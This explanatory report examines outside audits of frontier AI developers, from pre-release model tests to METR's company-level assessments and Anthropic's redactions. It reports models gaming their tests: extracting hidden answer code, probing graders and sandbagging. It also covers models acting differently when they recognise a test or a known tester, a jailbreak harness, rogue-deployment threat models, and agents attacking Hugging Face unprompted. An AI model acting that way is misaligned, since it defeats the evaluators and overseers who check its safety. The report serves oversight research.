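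Anthropic's experiment is a working example of how to test for habitual approval, although the company ran it on its own product. Some of its outside testing covered only the automated part. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Other authors recommend broader practices but don't report an audit that follows them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that neither testing before release nor reviewing finished output can catch every error, so people need to assess an agent while it works. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that most benchmarks don't measure how well a system supports human oversight.

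Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and running "streak audits", in which a second person checks the work of anyone who has approved many submissions in a row. An auditor learns less from a streak when the normal approval rate is high. If every review had the same independent 42% chance of approval, ten approvals in a row would happen by chance about once in 6,000 tries. For permission prompts that users approve 97% of the time, fifty approvals in a row would happen by chance about 22% of the time. The auditor would learn more there from a planted command.

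## Independent tests of models and what can invalidate them

An outside auditor who wants to plant a dangerous command in a company's agent needs the company's cooperation. Testing a model before release takes even more cooperation, because only the developer has the model. The developer decides which version the testers get, for how long and with which safeguards, and usually reviews what they write before they publish it.

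### What developers ask outsiders to do

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside assessment. In an independent evaluation, an organisation applies its own tests to a risk such as cyberattacks or deception. In a methodology review, outsiders examine how OpenAI ran its own tests. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their field and answer a survey about how much the model helped.

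OpenAI chose a methodology review for its open-weight gpt-oss models. It wanted to know whether a criminal could retrain a downloaded model to help with biological or cyber attacks. Few outsiders could afford to run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and spent several weeks showing reviewers the results and collecting their recommendations. It changed the retraining procedure in response to some recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

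*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, classifies outside assessments by purpose. Confirmation checks whether the developer's own tests support its conclusions. Robustness assessments test the same conclusions with different methods, such as the assessors' own tests or attacks on the safeguards. Supplementation gives the developer expertise or staff it lacks.

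A statement that "external experts tested the model" could refer to any of these. A biologist who wrote questions for the developer's test has supplemented the developer's work but hasn't confirmed the result. Confirmation can also miss problems, because rerunning a test won't reveal that it measures the wrong thing, and reviewing its design won't reveal that somebody ran it badly. The Forum also warns that documents describe how safeguards were meant to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

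### Access and time before release

OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards to evaluate (METR, 2026). It also supplied its answers to a questionnaire about risk, a guide to setting up its Codex coding agent, and access to the model's reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate reasoning. A tester who sees only a model's final answers may be unable to tell whether it could not do a task or deliberately did it badly.

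OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model on 23 April, shows how little time some testers get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two unfinished versions between 2 and 9 April. These versions differed slightly from the released model, so SecureBio planned to repeat its tests.

A week is a short time for an independent test of a model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its main test of agents involves about 1,000 runs, six for each task. The runs could in theory be done in a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because METR has to set up the model, restart failed runs and have people review suspicious successes. If the developer delivers a new version partway through, some of the finished work can also become obsolete. Apollo Research received one early version of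 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

Short deadlines also leave little time to check fixes. The UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work, and it succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't check the final setup because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the released version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside red-teamers had found and verified. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the released version also blocked the institute's jailbreak.

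### Permission to publish

OpenAI's outside testers sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all the testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. A tester who hopes for another contract may still have reason to avoid offending the company.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that evaluators can publish without OpenAI's approval if they test the model independently after its release. But the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat the outputs of non-public models as confidential, and they count every unreleased "snapshot" as a non-public model. Pre-release testers often receive early snapshots that are never released, so they may need permission to publish those results even after the final model is public.

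METR said that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Disclosing these terms makes the report more useful, though readers still can't know whether another tester's unfavourable report went unpublished.

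### Matching the test to the claim

Under OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluations, the evaluator states the claim, chooses a harness that suits it, reports the budget and checks for problems that could invalidate the result.

| Claim | Suitable harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do a certain kind of task | the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably have | why the setup is realistic, and what it cost |
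| System A does better than system B | one harness, or a fixed set of harnesses, for both | the shared tasks, scoring, budget and known limitations |
| The safeguards can withstand an attack | the strongest credible attack by the attacker in question | the attack strategy, the active safeguards and the effort allowed |

The harness can determine whether an ability appears in a test at all. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant information during long tasks. Testing the model without compaction would have understated its ability.

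Attackers can build harnesses too. The UK institute's testers used Codex to build one that inserted their jailbreak into the conversation and kept it there from turn to turn, even after the safeguards had blocked a request. Someone who typed a few prompts by hand might have judged the safeguards much stronger.

OpenAI suggests Codex as one possible shared harness for comparing models. Using the same harness for every model is fair in one sense, but Codex may suit OpenAI's models better because OpenAI built it. An evaluator could repeat the comparison with a rival's harness to see whether the ranking changes.

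Many conclusions about safety are also comparisons. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment that found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. (Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend.) This helps a developer decide whether to replace an old model. But if each new model were slightly riskier than the last, every one could pass such a test while the total risk kept growing.

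### Reporting the budget

An agent's budget includes the number of attempts, the time and the tokens it is allowed. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In one of the UK institute's cyber tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. If this is a relative gain, a model that completed 10 steps of an attack with the smaller budget could complete about 16 with the larger one. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so the score at that budget was a lower bound on what the model could do.

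GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of the institute's simulated intrusion into a company network in one of ten attempts. The institute estimated that an expert would need 20 hours. One success in ten may sound reassuring, but an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI recommends considering the expected cost of a success:

expected cost per success = cost per attempt / chance of success per attempt.

If each attempt used the full 100 million tokens and had a 10% chance of success, a success would take a billion tokens on average. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, that would cost $2,000. The estimate is rough, because ten attempts are too few to distinguish a 10% success rate from one several times higher.

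The number of attempts also affects what "solved" means. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of its 11 long cyber challenges, only two more than GPT-5.4, but its average success rate was nearly three times as high, at 26% compared with 9%. In OpenAI's own simulated attacks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials, so a model with only a 5% chance per trial would pass about 56% of the time.

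### When a model exploits the test

A model can get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's time horizon shows how much this can matter. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to the results of more than 100 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The curve has the form

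*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

If *β* is 1 and a model succeeds on 60% of eight-hour tasks, its time horizon is 12 hours. If reviewers find that a third of those successes came from cheating and count them as failures, its success rate falls to 40% and its time horizon to 5.3 hours. GPT-5.4's time horizon fell similarly, from about 13 hours to about 6, when METR excluded successes gained by reward hacking.

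GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to measure because METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score it. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
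|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding the answer key. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the time horizon. METR had also warned in May 2026 that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

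METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement was reasonable, but it relied partly on the developer's evidence because the independent measurement had failed.

### Refusals, leaked answers and broken tasks

A model that refuses dangerous questions can look less knowledgeable than it is. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests, but scored highly on those they answered. It therefore also reports "refusal-corrected" scores, which can be too high if the refused questions were harder than the rest. If a model refuses half the questions and gets 80% of the others right, its score could have been anywhere from 40% to 90% if it had answered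 them all.

For one of its own biology tests, OpenAI reports both the model's ordinary score and the score it would get if every refusal counted as a correct answer, which gives readers a range. Testing a version of the model that rarely refuses is even better, if the developer will provide one.

Contamination can inflate a model's test scores. The model may have seen the answers in training or find them online during the test. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

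A test can be faulty because a task lacks a file it needs or is scored on a requirement missing from the instructions. On OpenAI's test for hateful content, the share of acceptable answers fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. A developer has more reason to look for mistakes behind a bad score than behind a good one, so an outside tester should read samples of both.

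### When a model recognises the test

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study of 1,000 transcripts in which leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

A model that recognises a test may respond by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing abilities. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that didn't do so on any of Apollo Research's sandbagging tests. In one test, it had an incentive to score below 50% but answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. In that test, 52% of its samples showed signs of evaluation awareness, and in some it called the exercise a sandbagging test.

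GPT-5.5 might therefore have answered honestly because it knew Apollo was checking. The 48% of samples in which it did not mention a test provide some evidence against this, since it would have been right in about 99.2% of them even if they contained all its wrong answers. However, it could have recognised a test without mentioning it.

Later results were harder to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware of tests or only less likely to show it. According to Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its grading criteria more often than its predecessor at the same level of reasoning effort. Forkast concluded that the model had learned to hide its awareness, but the evidence doesn't establish that, because a model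 can reason about how its work will be graded without suspecting a safety test.

METR found the model's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect and report such problems. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This makes good results hard to use as evidence of safety. To address this, METR proposes deeper access to the developer's internal systems than an ordinary pre-release test provides.

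Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when nothing real seems to be at stake. They identified patterns of internal activity associated with test awareness, then used them to steer models towards or away from it and compared the results. An auditor with white-box access could use this method to estimate how much test awareness affects a model's behaviour.

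Evaluation awareness sometimes prevents testers from reaching any firm conclusion. Ivanov reports that Apollo gave it as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment. According to Apollo Research (2026), the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to minimise the risk that models deceive their evaluators and to leave a safety margin for the limitations of their assessments. That margin should be wider if testers can't rule out evaluation awareness.

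### Models that respond to who is testing them

A model may also change its behaviour because of who seems to be using it. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, a study from the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, tested this with 280 user identities in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
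- celebrities from outside AI
- invented members of the general public

The researchers mostly used Claude Code, which shows the model the email address of the user's account. They added a short memory file with the user's name and background. For each identity, the model predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to potentially harmful requests. Every identity got the same four kinds of task, with about 100 items per task, so any consistent difference had to come from the identity.

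On average, the differences were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident of solving a problem. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused requests about as often as it did for the general public. Identities with the same employers but unknown names produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so both the name and the employer seemed to matter.

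Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its predictions fell by 5.0 points. Chance would typically move one person's average by about half a point. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion, but this estimate is less certain because it averages a drop of 11 points with her published email address and 3.3 with one the researchers made up. Zhong and colleagues stress that the results reflect how models respond to a name and imply nothing about the person.

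The researchers then tested Askell's name on 24 models from six families. Twenty-two were less confident with her than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning traces, but the newest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, so reading the traces would rarely reveal the effect.

The study mostly measured what models said about themselves and how they graded, not what they did in long tasks, so it doesn't show that models behave more safely for famous researchers. It also kept tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and dropped others that had not, including one in which the model judged whether a transcript contained reward hacking. The user's identity may therefore have less effect on answers to clear-cut questions. Three of four detailed sets of criteria eliminated the difference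 in grading.

Professional testers still have reason to worry, because their accounts, folders and files can reveal what they do. In a separate experiment, the researchers invented 32 employees of leading AI developers who tested AI alignment, for example by red-teaming Claude for misaligned behaviour at Anthropic. These identities lowered Claude's confidence by an average of 3.8 points, and with some of them Claude discussed being evaluated in 48% of its responses. An outside tester who logs in with a work address might see more cautious behaviour than a customer would.

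Testers can check whether a system treats them differently by running the same probes under their own identity and under those of ordinary customers. Detecting small differences requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 10% at the usual significance level, testers would need about 430 independent conversations under each identity. Their report should also state what information about the user was available to the model.

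### Whether sampling real use would help

One proposed remedy is to sample real conversations without giving the model any sign that it is being checked. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need to do this because they can't trust test environments alone. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study, doubts that having people review random conversations is enough, because it doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

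Real conversations include the names, files and histories that invented ones lack, but they are available only after people have used the model, and serious failures may be too rare to find at random. For example, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses would break its harassment policy if no other safeguards intervened. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 responses would have only about a 43% chance of containing a violation. Sampling also exposes users' private conversations to reviewers.

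OpenAI got that estimate by a method that partly answers Steinhardt's objection. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.4, removed identifying details and had the new model write the last response. It did something similar with its employees' coding sessions, using a simulator to supply the results of the agent's actions. Given a real session and a simulated one, another model identified the real one only 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

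A developer can therefore test realistic behaviour before the public uses a model. But the conversations come from users of the previous model, who could not try what only the new one can do. OpenAI also acknowledges that its estimates can be substantially biased. An outside auditor would need the company to supply the conversations or run the test. Such samples work best alongside deliberate attacks, which can expose problems that users haven't yet encountered.

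### Whether companies act on the findings

Even a valid test protects nobody if the developer ignores the result. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026) looked for public evidence that developers had responded to evaluation findings. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 of these met its criteria for significant risk.

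They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). A response counted only if the company described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the outside finding. They found that governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

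The 86% may include risks that companies addressed, since a developer might fix a flaw quietly to avoid helping attackers, or fix it without crediting the tester. Companies can also fall short of the standard by being vague. OpenAI publicly described the UK institute's jailbreak and said it had made "several updates" to its safeguards, but didn't specify them in that account. An outsider can't judge from such a statement whether the response was proportionate.

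The Belfer paper compares AI testing with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. A testing contract could include some of these without waiting for a law. It could require the developer to answer each serious finding by a set date and provide the repaired version for retesting. It could also let the tester publish whether the repair worked, even if some details of the attack had to stay secret.

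## Outside assessments of whole AI companies

A test of one model before its release reveals little about what the company does with its other models. AI developers use new models internally before customers can, and some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report, its own assessment of the dangers its models pose. In it, the company disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outside tester contracted to examine only upcoming products would not have tested Model 2.

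A company can also go wrong in how it runs a well-tested model. Since May 2025, Anthropic has deployed models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported that contractors held 133 million chats without these classifiers until April 2026. A red team that attacked the public version would have missed this. To find it, someone had to ask where else the company was running its models and which safeguards were active there.

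### From models to companies

METR, which measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, began by testing models one at a time. It lists fifteen reports on such tests between March 2023 and September 2026. Developers cooperated in twelve of them. The other three cover the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without involving their developers.

In October 2025 METR reviewed a company's argument about risk. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that the same would hold for future models within a stated range. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public version left out. (A redaction is the removal of information from a published assessment, usually at the developer's request.)

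A month later, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out the plan to assess whole companies. METR would periodically examine each company "as an entity" and combine the results into public reports on the whole industry. It wanted to know whether AI companies together posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of their systems. With regular assessments, a company can't avoid scrutiny by keeping a model in-house.

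Reviewing a company's reasoning can also lead it to change what it tells the public. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, on the danger of a model automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways the second version anticipated. It listed the differences between the two versions so readers could see how its opinion had changed.

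### The first Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first company-level exercise, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning records. They also gave it non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was going.

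METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report about all four, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could therefore use non-public information when forming its view, but readers might not see everything its conclusion was based on.

METR asked whether AI agents working inside the companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt such actions) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

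An agent that maintains a company's training software has the means for a rogue deployment if it can start copies of itself on the company's computers and keep them running. Evidence of motive might come from earlier tests in which the model pursued a goal that nobody had given it. The agent has the opportunity if nobody would notice the extra copies. A rogue deployment requires all three, so an assessor can look for the weakest.

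METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It based this judgement on six key facts drawn from its own tests of internal and public models, information from the companies, published safety reports and other literature, and a red-teaming exercise inside Anthropic.

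This conclusion is reassuring only for a short time, because the companies' main protection against a lasting rogue deployment was the agents' limited ability, and that ability was growing quickly. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Opportunity depends partly on the people who supervise the agents, and a company may describe its oversight as better than it is. For example, a company may require an employee to approve risky commands, but in Anthropic's own experiment with Claude Code, only 13.6% of the testers refused a clearly dangerous one. An assessor who asks how staff monitor agents should therefore also ask for evidence of how often they catch a planted error.

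### What the companies could keep out

The four companies had no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval. However, METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol still needed OpenAI's approval.

But METR also wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability". It explained that any company could leave without public notice at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left. If companies with damaging findings left, the published report would look reassuring however bad those findings were.

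Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective call, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It said that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information had been important to those conclusions.

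METR's working relationships with the companies also affected smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It did so partly to stay on good terms with the companies. Any careful writer would also drop a claim they couldn't defend, so readers can't tell which motive mattered more in a given case.

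The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date. In response, METR made minor edits to correct facts or add information. It stood by its conclusions despite these concessions.

Under these terms, a government can learn a good deal from the report about whether internal AI agents deserve attention, but the report is much less useful to a business choosing between the four companies, because METR avoided comparing them.

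### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next assessment covered only how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models may develop models with dangerous abilities faster than it can learn to control them.

METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, which comes to a little over half a year of one person's work. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR called its access "unprecedented" in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The access included forecasts for a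 future model and measurements from several stages of training.

METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = recent growth per year / earlier growth per year.

If the score had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 points in a year, the acceleration would be 1.9, meaning that one year would bring nearly as much progress as two years did before.

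| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The estimated acceleration also depends heavily on the earlier period. If Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, and its normal pace was 13 points a year instead of 10, the same recent growth would give an acceleration of only about 1.5 times.

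METR offered two explanations for why the estimate was lower when it included all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The index covers only well-specified, gradable tasks, and Anthropic's models have come close to the top scores on many of them. How far the gains extend to open-ended research is uncertain.

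Inside access improved the evidence in at least one way. Mowshowitz argues that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could explain the recent rise as a single jump, but that the scores of newer internal models made a lasting change of pace more likely. Adding those models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### What staff said about working with AI

METR also used what employees told it about working with AI. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more experiments. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

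Even if the employees were right, the company would progress less than 12 times as fast, because waiting for training runs limits the gain however quickly people write code. Suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI speeds up 12-fold and half to waiting for training runs, which AI does not shorten. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of its former time, so it finishes only 1.8 times as fast. Employees may also misjudge their own speed, and those who volunteer to vote in a chat poll are probably more enthusiastic than their colleagues.

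METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the pace of progress had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times its earlier rate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and the METR team was not unanimous about the overall conclusion.

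### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but readers could not examine much of the evidence for them.

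A table in the assessment describes what METR saw but could not discuss, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz especially regretted the omission of the bottleneck analysis. Bottlenecks help determine whether research will keep accelerating or soon slow down, so outside forecasters have little to work with without those details.

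Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is somewhat persuasive, because publishing ways to speed up research could worsen the danger that METR was studying. But the same reason would justify removing almost anything a competitor might like to know, and outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic applied it narrowly.

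The gap matters more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another team might have reached a different figure from the same material.

Anthropic also ended METR's check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Nothing in the public account suggests that the result would have embarrassed the company, but Anthropic was able to stop the part of METR's planned work that came closest to an audit of what a company does about safety.

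### A disagreement over an early warning

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined what Anthropic had told the public in August about the risks of automated research. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

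In its public report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers from the unpublished version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

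METR was right about the wording. Saying which side of a threshold an estimate falls on conveys little when the estimate is that close and the uncertainty is wide. If errors in either direction were equally likely, an estimate of 1.97 would mean nearly even odds that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which lowers those odds. Still, a reader of the public report would not have guessed that the question was close, and only someone who had read both versions could point this out.

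Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further than her organisation. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She wrote this in November, when Anthropic had newer models than the ones it had on 15 July.

Delay makes this kind of review less useful for confirming early warnings. METR published its verdict on the July models 16 weeks after the date it concerned. If progress was twice as fast as before, Anthropic made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in about 32.

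METR's three sets of terms differed as follows:

| | Four-company pilot | Acceleration assessment | Review of Anthropic's August report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | strongest internal models, their reasoning records and company information | internal metrics, test scores, forecasts and about 15 interviews | private version of the report and other non-public data |
| What a company could remove | any non-public information about itself | any non-public information | any non-public information |
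| What METR said about redactions | mentioned those it judged highly relevant | disclosed that most of the best evidence was missing | described all those important to its conclusions |

The companies had much the same power to redact in all three exercises, but redactions damaged the acceleration assessment far more than the pilot, probably in part because the questions differed. METR could use tests and public documents to support a broad statement about what agents could "plausibly" do, but a numerical estimate of research speed depended on figures that a competitor would value. Assessors who want to publish their evidence should consider, when they choose a question, whether the answer will depend on such figures.

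### Embedded evaluators

The assessment at Anthropic became an early trial of a more permanent arrangement. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to improve AI models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to.

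A company's promise to slow down is hard to trust if nobody can check it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. He committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access immediately, whatever its rivals did.

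Continuous access could solve some of the problems of testing before release. An evaluator who stays on site doesn't have to finish in a week and can check fixes later. One who watches training may notice a model learning to hide bad behaviour, which a test of the finished model could miss.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving this access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as details of training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

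Anthropic asks that evaluators have expertise and be independent. Independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it accepts free access and tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It needs access to do the work, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

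### Whether METR can act as a check

Gyges (2026) criticized the plan in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a newsletter article published soon after Amodei's essay. The article argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it holds.

Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. A similar issue arose in the November work, when a member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before the project, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

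Disclosure and a second reviewer are reasonable remedies for one person's conflict of interest, but they can't do much about a whole field in which the experts know each other. An assessor who has never met anyone at an AI company may lack the knowledge to spot a misleading answer. Teams that combine specialists who understand the technology with experienced auditors from other industries could help.

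The November reports weaken Gyges's case in that METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold and put the scale of the redactions at the top of its assessment, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do. They also strengthen it, because Anthropic could decline individual requests, ended the check on computing power and chose which evidence the public saw. METR controlled its methods and conclusions but could not make Anthropic disclose anything.

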